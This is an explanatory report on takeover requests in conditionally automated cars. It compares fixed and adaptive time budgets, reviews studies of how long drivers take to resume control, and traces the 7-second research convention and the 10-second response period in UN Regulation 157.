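# Fixed and Adaptive Time Budgets for Takeover Requests in Automated Vehicles

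## What is a takeover request, and what is its time budget?

Some cars can drive themselves, but only on certain roads and in certain conditions. When such a car is about to leave the conditions it can handle, it signals the person in the driver's seat to start driving again. That signal is a takeover request (UN vehicle rules call it a transition demand). Researchers use the term "system limit" for the point where the automation can no longer drive. It may be a place, such as the end of a motorway, or a moment, such as the start of heavy rain. The time budget is the time between the request and the system limit.

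SAE International's standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the vocabulary for driving automation, which it sorts into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Takeover requests apply mainly to Level 3, or conditional automation.

A driver in a Level 3 car on a motorway is watching a film on the built-in screen while the car steers, keeps its distance and monitors the traffic. A few hundred metres ahead, a lorry has dropped its load across the lane, and this car's automation cannot drive around it. The car sounds a chime, displays a message and stops the film. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h, requires the car to stop the film. The driver now has to look up, work out what is happening and steer into the next lane.

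At Level 2 the driver could not watch a film. A Level 2 car also steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. *Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues, 2019) describes the driver as an immediate fallback, ready to take control with little notice. At Level 4 the driver could keep watching the film, because the car has to handle its own limits without human help. Level 3 falls between the two: the driver may stop watching the road but has to stay available. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary that reproduces the SAE wording, describes someone "receptive" to the car's requests and able to drive when one comes.

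### The sequence of a takeover

The time budget depends largely on how early the car detects the limit. The United Nations regulation separates planned events, which the car can know about in advance (such as a motorway exit on the route), from unplanned ones, such as roadworks, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. The car can choose when to make the request for a planned event, but it must make the request as soon as it detects an unplanned one, so the budget is whatever time remains. If the automation never detects the problem, it makes no request.

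McDonald and colleagues divide a driver's response to a takeover request into physical, visual and cognitive processes. The driver moves their hands back to the wheel and their feet to the pedals. They look at the road ahead and then scan it more widely, while making sense of the scene and choosing what to do. These processes run in parallel, so the slowest one determines how long the response takes. That is often the cognitive process, but a driver who is eating may decide to change lanes before finding somewhere to put the food.

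The driver then makes the first deliberate steering or braking input, and next carries out the evasive manoeuvre, seeing the effect of each action and correcting. The takeover ends only when the car is travelling stably again. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026), an experiment with smells and sounds as reminders, treats the first input as an incomplete measure because a fast reaction can still lead to abrupt braking or a badly coordinated swerve.

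Most studies report one number, the takeover time, but they do not all measure it to the same point. The international standard ISO 21959 defines it as the time from the request to "the start of manual driving". *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that researchers interpret this phrase in two ways. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, for instance with hands on the wheel. Others measure until the first conscious control input, which they usually detect as a steering-wheel angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed past 10% of its travel. The review uses the conscious input, partly because earlier experiments found that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet into place varies little between situations. This report does the same, except where a study measured something else.

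The car may use yet another endpoint. Under the UN regulation, the automation can switch off during a request once the driver is holding the wheel and the car has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road. A driver who grips the wheel, looks ahead for a second and then steers could therefore have three different takeover times for the same event.

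### Dividing up the budget

*Determination of Takeover Time Budget Based on Analysis of Driver Behavior* (Tanshi and Söffker, 2022) defines the time budget as the time from the request until the car reaches the critical situation if present conditions, such as speed, persist. The review by Liang and colleagues adds the assumption that the car stays in its lane. McDonald and colleagues instead count from the event that causes the trouble to the impending crash. If a lorry's load falls ten seconds before impact and the car takes three seconds to detect it and issue a request, their budget is ten seconds and Tanshi and Söffker's is seven, which is all the time a driver watching a film would have to respond.

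Those seconds have to cover more than the first touch of the controls. Gold (2016), in *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance*, defined the budget as the time for the takeover and the manoeuvre together. Whatever remains after the first deliberate input is the takeover buffer:

**time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer**

This equation has two uses that are easy to confuse. After a takeover, a researcher subtracts the takeover time from the budget to find the buffer. Before a takeover, a designer has to predict the takeover time and add a chosen buffer to set the budget. Suppose the car predicts a takeover time of 3 seconds and adds a buffer of 5, for a budget of 8 seconds. If the driver needs 5 seconds to take over, only 3 seconds of buffer remain. A planned buffer therefore has to cover prediction errors as well as leave time to steer.

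*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) splits the buffer again, into a safety buffer, which the driver uses to carry out the manoeuvre, and a comfort buffer, which is the time left once no further evasive action is necessary. The table applies these definitions to the film example, with the car at 100 km/h and invented but plausible timings.

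| Interval | Starts | Ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time budget | Request | System limit, at unchanged speed and lane | 7.0 s |
| Takeover time | Request | First deliberate input | 3.0 s |
| Takeover buffer | First deliberate input | System limit | 4.0 s |
| Manoeuvre part of the buffer | First deliberate input | End of evasive action | 2.5 s |
| Leftover part of the buffer | End of evasive action | System limit | 1.5 s |

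The car calculates the budget at the moment of the request, assuming unchanged speed and lane, so the figure no longer holds once anyone brakes or steers. Suppose the driver in the example brakes after 3 seconds instead of changing lanes, slowing steadily at 4 m/s². The car stops about 15 m short of the load, almost 10 seconds after the request. Subtracting that time from the 7-second budget gives a leftover of about minus 3 seconds, even though the car hasn't crashed. The split into manoeuvre and leftover therefore suits a lane change, which participants in that 2025 study had to make, much better than a full stop.

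### Seconds are also metres

At constant speed, a time budget determines how far before the system limit the request must come. That distance in metres is the speed in km/h divided by 3.6, multiplied by the budget in seconds. A budget of seven seconds corresponds to about 194 m at 100 km/h, and ten seconds corresponds to about 361 m at 130 km/h.

When the car discovers an obstacle on the way, its speed and the distance at which it recognises the obstacle limit the time budget. If the sensors first recognise the fallen load at 200 m, the largest possible budget is 9.0 seconds at 80 km/h, 7.2 seconds at 100 km/h and 5.5 seconds at 130 km/h. The car can get a longer budget only by receiving information earlier or driving more slowly, not through a software setting.

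If the obstacle is moving, the time budget depends on the closing speed. In one of Tanshi and Söffker's simulated scenarios, a car travelling at 130 km/h comes up behind a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. The gap shrinks at 80 km/h, so a seven-second time budget corresponds to about 156 m, compared with 253 m for a stationary obstacle.

### The time budget and the response period

Two figures often come up in discussions of takeover requests: seven seconds in research and ten seconds in rules and products. They usually measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict.

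In most simulator studies, a time budget of 7 seconds means that the car will hit an obstacle in 7 seconds if nobody acts. In the 2025 experiment by Liang and colleagues, the car was travelling at 100 km/h and issued the request 7 seconds before it would have reached a collision scene blocking its lane.

The "10 seconds" in rules and products is usually the response period, the time the driver has to respond before the car starts to stop itself. Under the United Nations regulation, the car keeps driving during this period. It may slow down, but it may not stop unless the situation requires it, for instance because something is in the way. It must also step up its warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still has not responded, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than 10 seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure.

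A minimal risk manoeuvre is the car's own action when no driver takes over, usually a controlled stop with the hazard lights on. The car may stop in its lane or, if it can change lanes safely, somewhere better such as the hard shoulder. It should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², though the regulation allows harder braking very briefly or in a severe failure. The driver can still take over while the car slows. The term may change. The GlobalAutoRegs database entry *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)* describes a change to draft global rules that would replace the term, in one table, with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

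So when a response period runs out, the car starts braking. When a simulator's time budget runs out, the car hits something. To compare the two, one has to add the stop. If a car travels at speed *v* through the whole response period and then brakes steadily at a rate *a*, its stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*. Dividing by *v* turns that distance into seconds of budget:

**time budget needed to stop before the limit = response period + *v*/2*a***

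At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 m during a 10-second response period and another 163 m while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². The total of 524 m corresponds to a time budget of about 14.5 seconds at its initial speed, although the car would take about 19 seconds to stop because it slows as it brakes. At 100 km/h, a 7-second budget leaves only about 3.5 seconds for the response period if the car is to stop in time at the same gentle braking rate. A 7-second time budget and a 10-second response period therefore differ by far more than three seconds when measured on the same scale.

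The regulation requires this full margin only for planned events, where the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the limit even if the driver does nothing. For the fallen load, the car must make the request on detection, and a separate rule requires it to be able to stop behind a blocked lane. A driver who never looks up from the film should therefore end up in a stationary car, perhaps after hard braking, whereas the same inaction would cause a crash in many simulators. Even a specialist paper, by Liang and colleagues in 2025, cites the 10 seconds that Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers as a real-world case of the same fixed-budget approach as the 7 seconds used in the laboratory.

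### Fixed and adaptive budgets

A fixed budget is the same number of seconds for every driver and every situation, so the distance it covers depends on speed. A car with a fixed 7-second budget makes its request 156 m from the limit at 80 km/h and 253 m from it at 130 km/h. The budget is a target that the car may miss, since an obstacle just beyond a bend can leave less time than the designers intended.

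An adaptive budget is one that the car sets separately for each request. It can adapt to the situation alone, giving every driver longer in dense traffic than on an empty road. *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving* describes a test that compared a fixed 7 seconds with variable budgets of 6, 5 and 4 seconds across three takeover scenarios. Adapting can therefore mean giving drivers less time as well as more. A budget can also adapt to the driver alone. If cameras suggest that the driver is drowsy or absorbed in a film, the car might make its request earlier than it would for someone already looking at the road.

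Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long a particular driver will need to take over in a particular situation, then add a buffer. For an unplanned obstacle, even this budget cannot exceed the time left when the car detects it, unless the car slows down.

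## How long do drivers take, and why do they differ?

Drivers in experiments take over in a little under three seconds on average, but the average depends heavily on what they have to do in the experiment. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected results from 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all of them in driving simulators. The mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds.

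Each of those figures is the mean time for a group of drivers under one set of conditions. A study that tested people with and without a phone in hand, for example, contributed two means, and the 129 studies together contributed 520. Individual times varied more than these means. The highest mean came from an experiment by Politis and colleagues in which the car counted down from 60 seconds, and individual times had a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. In another experiment, participants only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, and they averaged 0.87 seconds. The overall figure of 2.72 seconds combines tasks as different as these, so it would be higher if researchers had run more countdowns and fewer emergencies.

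In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-emergency handovers, such as before a planned motorway exit. Their 26 participants, aged 20 to 52, sat in a simulator travelling at 70 mph in moderate traffic. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice asked them to resume control. Without a second task, their median time was 4.56 seconds, with a range from 1.97 to 25.75 seconds, Digital Trends reported. At 70 mph, the car would travel about 800 metres during the slowest response. Drivers with a second task took longer, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

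Manufacturers' test drivers on Californian roads were much faster. California used to require companies to report how long the person at the wheel took to resume manual control, as *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) explains. In 2019 Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi analysed field-test data from 2014 to 2017. Liang and colleagues count 1,143 takeovers in that analysis, from four manufacturers whose means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and they calculate an overall mean of 1.14. (Four companies in that range could not average 1.14 if each counted equally, so the companies with the fastest drivers must have supplied most of the takeovers.)

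Test drivers differ from ordinary users because their employers train them and California's rules required them to watch the road the whole time, much as a Level 2 driver must. Their 1.14 seconds shows roughly how fast an attentive professional can react, but it is little help in choosing a time budget for someone who is watching a film.

### What counts as taking over

Takeover times can differ by several seconds depending on where the measurement ends. In *It's about time!*, Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza (2022) timed several steps separately. Their participants rode in a Volvo on a test track while a driver hidden in the back seat simulated the automation. Participants could read or use a phone or tablet for about half an hour before the car issued a takeover request. They took over by holding down two buttons on the steering wheel for 0.6 seconds.

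Seventeen drivers received a takeover request 9 seconds before their car would have reached an obstacle. On average, they glanced at the display after 0.8 seconds, had a hand on the wheel after 2.7, looked at the road ahead after 3.4 and switched off the automation after 4.4. None steered around the obstacle until the car in front moved aside and revealed it, about 6 seconds after the request. If a driver didn't brake first, a takeover time measured to the first evasive steering would partly depend on when the obstacle came into view.

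Hands-on-wheel times also differ widely between experiments. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favarò, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) lists a simulator study by Petermeijer and colleagues in which drivers took 1.6 to 1.9 seconds on average to brake or put their hands on the wheel. The request came 7 seconds before they would have hit stationary cars. In a study by Forster and colleagues, drivers reading a magazine on an empty road took 5.66 to 7.84 seconds to put their hands on the wheel, although they looked up after about 1.3 seconds. So the finding that drivers return their hands to the wheel about equally fast in every situation probably holds only when the situations are similarly urgent.

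According to the same list, Eriksson and Stanton timed drivers until the action was complete, which gives longer times than stopping at the first input. This difference in measurement explains some of the gap between their 4.56 seconds and the 2.72-second average.

### The slow drivers

Takeover times are right-skewed, with most clustered near the fast end and a minority much slower. People cannot respond in much less than a few tenths of a second, but they can take ten or twenty seconds. The slow minority pulls the mean above the median, which is the time of the middle driver. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 1.12 times the median in 14 studies that reported both.

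That difference, though small, implies a long tail. Statisticians often model response times with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. In a lognormal distribution with this ratio of mean to median, one takeover in twenty takes about twice the mean or longer. If the mean were 3 seconds, a 3-second budget would be too short for roughly 40% of takeovers, and a 6-second budget would be too short for about 5%.

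Dinparastdjadid (2020) measured slow takeovers directly in *Modeling Drivers’ Takeover from Conditional Automation*. In a high-fidelity simulator at 55 mph, participants answered trivia questions on a tablet while the car drove itself. They then faced five kinds of event, including a pedestrian, a slow vehicle and a stopped car revealed when the vehicle ahead moved away, with a time budget of 3, 6 or 9 seconds. The 648 takeovers analyzed took between 0.17 and 6.47 seconds.

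For the stopped car, the mean takeover time was 2.34 seconds, and 85% of takeovers had happened within 3.72 seconds (the 85th percentile). The gap between the mean and the 85th percentile ranged from 0.14 to 1.76 seconds across all combinations of event, time budget and visual surroundings, so adding the same allowance to every mean would not consistently give the 85th percentile.

Dinparastdjadid then used quantile regression, which estimates how a condition changes chosen points in the distribution, here the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles, rather than the mean. The conditions generally had a larger effect at the 85th percentile than at the median. The mean can hide such differences, since a new warning sound that made fast drivers a second faster and did nothing for slow ones would still improve it.

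Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.82) between the mean and the standard deviation of takeover times, so the mean helps to identify the conditions in which times are most spread out. But it doesn't show how slow the slowest drivers will be, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a generally safe budget.

The 85th percentile is also a weak safety standard, since about one takeover in seven is slower. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may come from far rarer cases, such as those at the 99.999th percentile. Only one takeover in 100,000 is slower than that, so an experiment with a few hundred takeovers cannot measure it.

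The published data probably also understate the tail. In a collision scenario, a driver who never responds has no takeover time, so the mean does not include that driver. Dinparastdjadid also excluded responses over 12 seconds, as well as those that came before the request or within 0.15 seconds of it. Such exclusions are reasonable for comparing conditions, but a designer choosing a budget needs to know how many drivers never responded.

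### What makes drivers faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of each cause in two main ways. They averaged the differences found in experiments that changed one factor and kept the rest constant. They also fitted a statistical model to all 520 means to separate the effects as far as the data allow. The model's baseline is a driver in a Level 3 car who is looking at a screen they are not holding, hears a warning sound and faces an urgent situation with no other traffic to consider. The predicted mean for this case is 2.15 seconds.

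| Change | Average difference within experiments | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Longer budget, or low instead of high urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Device in the hand | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 s (few studies) | not included |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s (few studies) | +0.43 s |
| Visual task, hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Predictable request | −0.54 s (few studies) | not included |
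| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | not included |
| Sound instead of, or added to, a visual signal | −1.41 s (few studies) | −0.51 s |

The first row compares experiments that changed the time budget with a model that uses a rating of urgency, which depends largely on the budget. "Few studies" means five or fewer.

The model uses a logarithmic scale, so its effects multiply. Holding a device lengthens the mean by 26%, and having to consider other traffic lengthens it by 20%. Together they raise a mean of 2.15 seconds to about 3.25. Holding a device therefore adds more seconds in situations where drivers are already slow.

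#### Phones, screens and mental load

Holding a device has one of the largest and most consistent effects on takeover time, though the two estimates of that effect differ widely. The delay is largely physical, because putting the device down and moving the arms takes longer than noticing and understanding the request. One of the slowest participants in Pipkorn and colleagues' study was using a phone and a notebook and had both feet up on the seat.

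Looking at a fixed screen adds much less time, a fifth to a third of a second. The evidence that purely mental work slows drivers is weak. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect, and Gold, who modelled 753 takeovers from six simulator experiments, found that the load from non-driving tasks had a rather small effect. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, tabulated by Liang and colleagues, younger drivers on a nearly empty road took an average of 2.58 seconds with no task and 2.76 seconds during a phone conversation. Older drivers in medium traffic were slightly faster during the conversation than without it.

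#### Fatigue and sleep

Drowsiness could matter more than any other factor in the table, but researchers know less about it. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their analysis because most studies did not record it. The few experiments in which drivers had their eyes closed suggest a delay of more than a second compared with alert drivers, but someone with closed eyes may be wide awake. A sleeping driver's takeover time belongs in the extreme tail of the distribution, so designers can learn almost nothing about it from the mean.

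#### Age

Studies disagree about whether older drivers take longer. Li and colleagues found that, among drivers who were reading in a low-urgency situation, older ones took 4.33 seconds and younger ones 3.61. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference in urgent situations, although their older group was marginally faster in some conditions. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of age across six experiments, most of which compared people in their twenties or younger with people of about seventy.

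One possible reason is that older drivers react more slowly but are also more cautious, so they start taking over sooner. Another is that "takeover performance" covers more than time. Gold's thesis lists age as a major factor in performance, but its measures of performance include acceleration and crash probability. In a later model of takeover time by Gold, Happee and Bengler, age had only a minor effect. Favarò, Eurich and colleagues tested 40 people in a simulator and found that the drivers over 55 strayed least from their lane after taking over. They saw no case for an age limit. On this evidence, a car that gave everyone over 65 a longer time budget would be relying on a poor predictor of takeover time.

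#### Traffic and surroundings

Other traffic usually slows drivers down because they have to check whether the next lane is free. In the experiment by Körber and colleagues, younger drivers without a task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. But a busier scene can also speed drivers up. Dinparastdjadid's participants averaged 1.52 seconds in visually demanding surroundings and 1.88 in simpler ones, possibly because the demanding scenes seemed more urgent.

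#### The signal

A purely visual request is a bad idea because someone looking at a tablet can miss it. Once the car also makes a sound or vibrates, other choices about the signal make little difference. Liang and colleagues tabulate an experiment by Yoon and colleagues that tested seven requests, using visual, audible and vibrating signals alone or combined, during two tasks. Mean times were all between 1.88 and 2.56 seconds, and single signals were generally slower than combinations. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, signals that point towards the hazard did not shorten takeover times, though they might help people choose the right manoeuvre.

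#### Practice and the individual driver

Drivers responded about a second faster to their second takeover request than to their first. Gold found that the improvement follows a logarithmic curve, steep at first and then flatter. Of the 129 studies, 92 tested the same people under several conditions, so many of the published times come from people who had already had a request or two that day and were expecting another. Someone whose car makes its first request after months of ownership may respond more slowly than the published averages.

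Gold also found that differences between drivers were a major source of the variation that remained after accounting for the conditions. Two people of the same age in the same traffic can have different habits, which can't be predicted from the type of road or the driver's age.

### Drivers with more time take longer

The length of the time budget has one of the largest effects on takeover time. Eriksson and Stanton's review of 25 earlier studies, as quoted by Zhang and colleagues, found these mean takeover times for the four most common budgets. The last column is the budget minus the mean takeover time.

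| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Mean takeover buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Each row of the table draws on different studies, so the budget may not explain the whole difference. But in experiments that changed only the budget, drivers also took longer when they had more time, by an average of 1.35 seconds. Pipkorn and colleagues report that McDonald and colleagues estimated an increase of 0.27 seconds in takeover time for each extra second of budget. The table implies an increase of almost half a second. By either estimate, drivers use part of the extra time before they act and keep the rest as a buffer.

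Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from Summala's research on ordinary braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they are motivated to. Drivers act as soon as they can when a collision is close, but when they have more time, they check the mirrors, adjust the seat and put the phone away before taking the wheel.

Observed takeover time therefore varies with the time budget. Suppose a driver takes 3 seconds with a 7-second budget. At McDonald and colleagues' rate, the same driver would take about 2.2 seconds with a 4-second budget and 3.8 seconds with a 10-second one. A designer who measured the 3 seconds and then chose a 10-second budget would expect a buffer of 7 seconds but get about 6.2, which is still more than the 4 seconds left by the 7-second budget.

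A fast response also does not show that the driver had time to understand the traffic. If a driver responds in 1.1 seconds under a 3-second budget, we learn only that such a response is possible.

Pipkorn and colleagues' test-track results seem to contradict the pattern. A second group of 16 drivers had 18 seconds instead of 9. Both groups took 2.7 seconds to get a hand on the wheel. The group with more time switched off the automation after 5.0 seconds instead of 4.4, but the difference could easily be chance, since the 95% interval ran from 0.63 seconds faster to 1.8 seconds slower. At 0.27 seconds per extra second of time budget, the additional 9 seconds should have added about 2.4 seconds, which is outside that interval.

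But the display gave both groups the same 6-second countdown for switching off the automation. Drivers with an 18-second budget had no way of knowing that they had twice as long as the other group before the obstacle. They responded to the deadline they could see, which fits the motivational explanation fairly well. The groups did differ afterwards. Drivers with the late request returned their eyes to the road for good after 5.7 seconds, and those with the early request after 9.3 seconds. These results suggest that the rule of 0.27 seconds per second applies when drivers can judge how much time they have, and that it may not carry over to a car that displays a fixed countdown whatever the real budget.

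Takeover time also varies with how much time drivers feel they have, even when the budget stays the same. Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the Role of Driver Perception in Takeover Time*, gave 57 drivers nine takeovers each, all with a 7-second budget, and varied the traffic and a memory task. After each takeover, drivers rated how demanding it had been and how capable they had felt. They generally took longer when they found the takeover more demanding, but they also took considerably longer when they found it easy and felt highly capable. Because drivers gave the ratings afterwards, their own performance may have influenced their answers. Still, drivers can evidently be slow either because they are struggling or because they see no reason to hurry, and we can't tell which from takeover time alone.

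### Simulators, test tracks and roads

Almost all of these times come from simulators. Drivers may feel less pressure to hurry there than on a road because a crash can't hurt anyone, and this would lengthen the times. Dinparastdjadid suggests that it may exaggerate the slowest times in particular.

There is little direct evidence on how takeover times in simulators compare with those in real cars. Zhang and colleagues found that simulator realism made no significant difference to takeover time. The means were 2.67 seconds for basic simulators, 2.84 for intermediate ones and 2.57 for the most realistic group. But that last group combined 40 studies in moving simulators with only five in real cars, so the analysis mostly compares simulators with each other.

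Eriksson and colleagues provide a more useful comparison because they measured the same kind of handover in a simulator and in a real Tesla. Favarò, Eurich and colleagues list the results as 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds in the Tesla, which supports the idea that people respond faster in a moving car. However, the Tesla was a Level 2 car and the drivers had no other task in either setting, so we can infer little about how long a film or a phone would delay someone on the road.

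The 1.14 seconds in the Californian reports and the 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis come from different kinds of drivers as well as different settings. The Californian drivers were trained employees who were watching the road, while those in the meta-analysis were mostly members of the public with something else to do. The gap therefore can't by itself show that real cars and simulators can give substantially different results, though Liang and colleagues take it as a sign of this. The test-track drivers, who were in a real car and free to read or use a phone, took 4.4 to 5.0 seconds to switch off the automation. That is slower than the average simulator result, but they spent part of that time finding and holding down the two buttons, and two drivers failed at the first attempt.

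## Why are budgets of 7 and 10 seconds so common?

The 7-second budget common in research goes back to a 2013 simulator experiment that compared it with 5 seconds, and drivers still struggled with 7. The 10-second figure comes from vehicle rules. The main United Nations rule sets it as a response period rather than a time budget, and no reason is given for the choice. There are decent reasons to have a standard figure, but neither figure originated in a finding that it gives drivers enough time.

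### The experiment behind the 7 seconds

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) examined how early an automated car has to alert a driver who has stopped paying attention to the road. The answer determines how far the sensors must reach and how fast the car may go.

The researchers put 32 BMW employees, with an average age of about 28, in one of the company's moving simulators. The simulated car drove itself at up to 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. The researchers told participants that the automation was flawless and that they could ignore the road unless they received a takeover request. Participants worked on a visual search task for 30 seconds at a time, with one-minute breaks. Half did the task on a handheld tablet and half on a screen in the centre console.

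After about 14 minutes, while the participant was busy with the task, the car sounded a tone and displayed an icon. At the same moment, the vehicle in front swerved aside and revealed a crash ahead. The participant could brake to a stop or steer into the free adjacent lane. The crash site was 5 seconds (167 m) away for half of the participants and 7 seconds (233 m) away for the rest. Each person faced the situation only once, so practice could not affect the results.

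A second group drove the same road by hand, without a warning tone. The researchers left out four people from each group, for reasons such as simulator sickness or having noticed the crash too early. The results for the remaining 41 were as follows.

| | Automated, 5 s | Automated, 7 s | By hand, 5 s | By hand, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers analysed | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Mean time to first deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s | – | – |
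| Mean time to first deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s | – | – |
| Mean peak acceleration | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given two more seconds braked 1.04 seconds later and steered 1.38 seconds later, so the buffer grew by about 1 second for braking and 0.6 seconds for steering. These delays, about 0.5 and 0.7 seconds per extra second of budget, are larger than the 0.27 seconds that McDonald and colleagues later estimated from many studies, but the groups were small, so the difference may not mean much.

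The last row of the table combines braking and sideways acceleration into one measure of how violent the manoeuvre was. Higher values mean that the tyres were closer to losing their grip. Drivers who had been using the automation reached values two to three times as high as those who had been driving by hand, but the difference between the 5-second and 7-second groups could easily be due to chance.

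The evidence for 7 seconds over 5 comes from other measures. With 7 seconds, more drivers steered around the crash instead of braking, and more checked their mirrors or looked over their shoulder. Three people in the 5-second group made an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. But most drivers in both groups still braked, which Gold and colleagues took as a sign that the drivers had too little time to decide. Only a minority in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so a vehicle in the blind spot could have caused a collision with either time budget.

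Gold and colleagues concluded that the effects of automation were still visible with a 7-second budget. They compared drivers who had been looking at a search task and had 7 seconds to take over with drivers who were already driving by hand and had 5 seconds. The first group had slightly more time left once they acted, but their peak acceleration was about twice as high, so the two extra seconds had not made up for the time spent looking at the task.

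The experiment therefore shows only that 7 seconds is probably better than 5 for a distracted driver at 120 km/h. It did not test 8 or 10 seconds, and thirteen people are too few to show that any budget is safe. Even if all thirteen had taken over perfectly, the true failure rate could have been as high as one in five. Holding the tablet made no significant difference, perhaps also because the groups were small. The much larger set of studies that Zhang and colleagues collected shows a clear delay for handheld devices.

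### How 7 seconds became a convention

By 2017, a budget of 7 seconds was one of the four most common in Eriksson and Stanton's review of earlier studies. Petermeijer and colleagues used it to study warning signals, and Liang and colleagues used it for all nine takeovers in their study of how demanding drivers find the task. Both groups needed a constant budget so that they could vary something else, and neither was testing whether 7 seconds was enough.

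Gold's own work shifted in the same way. The first of the six simulator experiments in Gold's 2016 thesis compares time budgets, and the other five examine automatic braking, mental and visual tasks, traffic density, non-driving tasks, and age together with trust in the automation. Studying these factors separately from the budget is sensible, because an experiment that varies both traffic and the budget needs far more participants to distinguish their effects.

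The 7-second budget probably also lasted because it works well in simulator studies. Drivers have to act promptly instead of finishing what they are reading, but most still have time for a controlled response, whereas a 3-second budget would mostly measure reflexes.

Experiments that all use a 7-second budget can show that phones slow drivers down and that heavy traffic makes lane changes harder, but they cannot show whether an eighth second would have prevented the bad takeovers. Repeated use of the budget can therefore be mistaken for evidence that it is long enough. Gold's statistical model is more useful for judging the effect of extra time, because the time budget was among its most important predictors of how well drivers took over. The model gives designers no particular reason to use 7 seconds in every situation.

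### The 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157

The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping requires a takeover request to leave "sufficient time" for a safe transition to manual driving. If the driver doesn't respond, a separate provision requires the system to wait at least 10 seconds after the request before starting a minimal risk manoeuvre.

A manufacturer could wait longer than the 10-second minimum, such as 12 or 15 seconds. Meeting the minimum doesn't automatically satisfy the general duty. If there were good evidence that drivers needed 14 seconds in some foreseeable situation, a manufacturer would have trouble arguing that 10 was enough there just because the figure appears elsewhere in the rules.

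The provisions on takeover requests cite no experiment and give no reason for preferring 10 seconds to 8 or 12. Still, 10 seconds is a reasonable choice given measured takeover times. It is more than three times the average that Zhang and colleagues found, and about twice what drivers on Pipkorn and colleagues' test track needed. But it isn't long enough for every driver, since the slowest in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took more than 25 seconds.

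The original regulation limited automated lane keeping to 60 km/h. At that speed, a car travels less than half as far in 10 seconds as it does at the current maximum of 130 km/h.

#### A warning that gets stronger

A takeover request must start with a visual signal and either a sound or something the driver can feel, such as a vibrating seat. The warning must escalate within 4 seconds, and the escalated warning must include a signal the driver can feel unless the car is standing still. It continues until the request ends, so an unresponsive driver gets at least 6 seconds of the escalated warning before the car begins its stop.

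This sequence matters when comparing the 10 seconds with laboratory results. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, the car gave a tone and an icon, and drivers could plainly see the crash. A driver on a real motorway may get a request for a reason they can't see through the windscreen, such as a failed sensor or the end of the permitted road, and may need the second, stronger signal to take it seriously.

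#### Checking that someone is there

A 10-second response period is only useful if a driver can respond, so the regulation also requires the car to monitor the driver. If the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car must issue a takeover request.

The car must also monitor whether the driver is available, using signs such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. At least two separate signs must have confirmed the driver's availability within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise the car must immediately give a distinctive warning, and if the driver doesn't react, it must issue a takeover request within 15 seconds.

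If a driver loses consciousness just after the car has confirmed both signs, the car may take 30 seconds to classify the driver as unavailable, warn for 15 seconds, then issue a takeover request and wait another 10. The car would then take 55 seconds to start stopping, even if the manufacturer begins the manoeuvre as early as the rule normally allows. At 130 km/h, it would travel about 2 km in that time. A manufacturer can shorten the first two steps, because the regulation allows the car to classify the driver as unavailable at any time.

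The checks make a fixed response period easier to defend, since they should catch many of the people for whom 10 seconds would be far too short. But they sort drivers into only two groups, available and unavailable. Someone with a phone in one hand and both feet on the seat blinks and moves normally, so the car would count them as available and could give them the same 10 seconds as a driver already watching the road. Even when the car detects that the driver's seat is empty, it has to wait 10 seconds for a response before it starts the minimal risk manoeuvre, unless there is a severe failure.

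### Other rules, with and without a number

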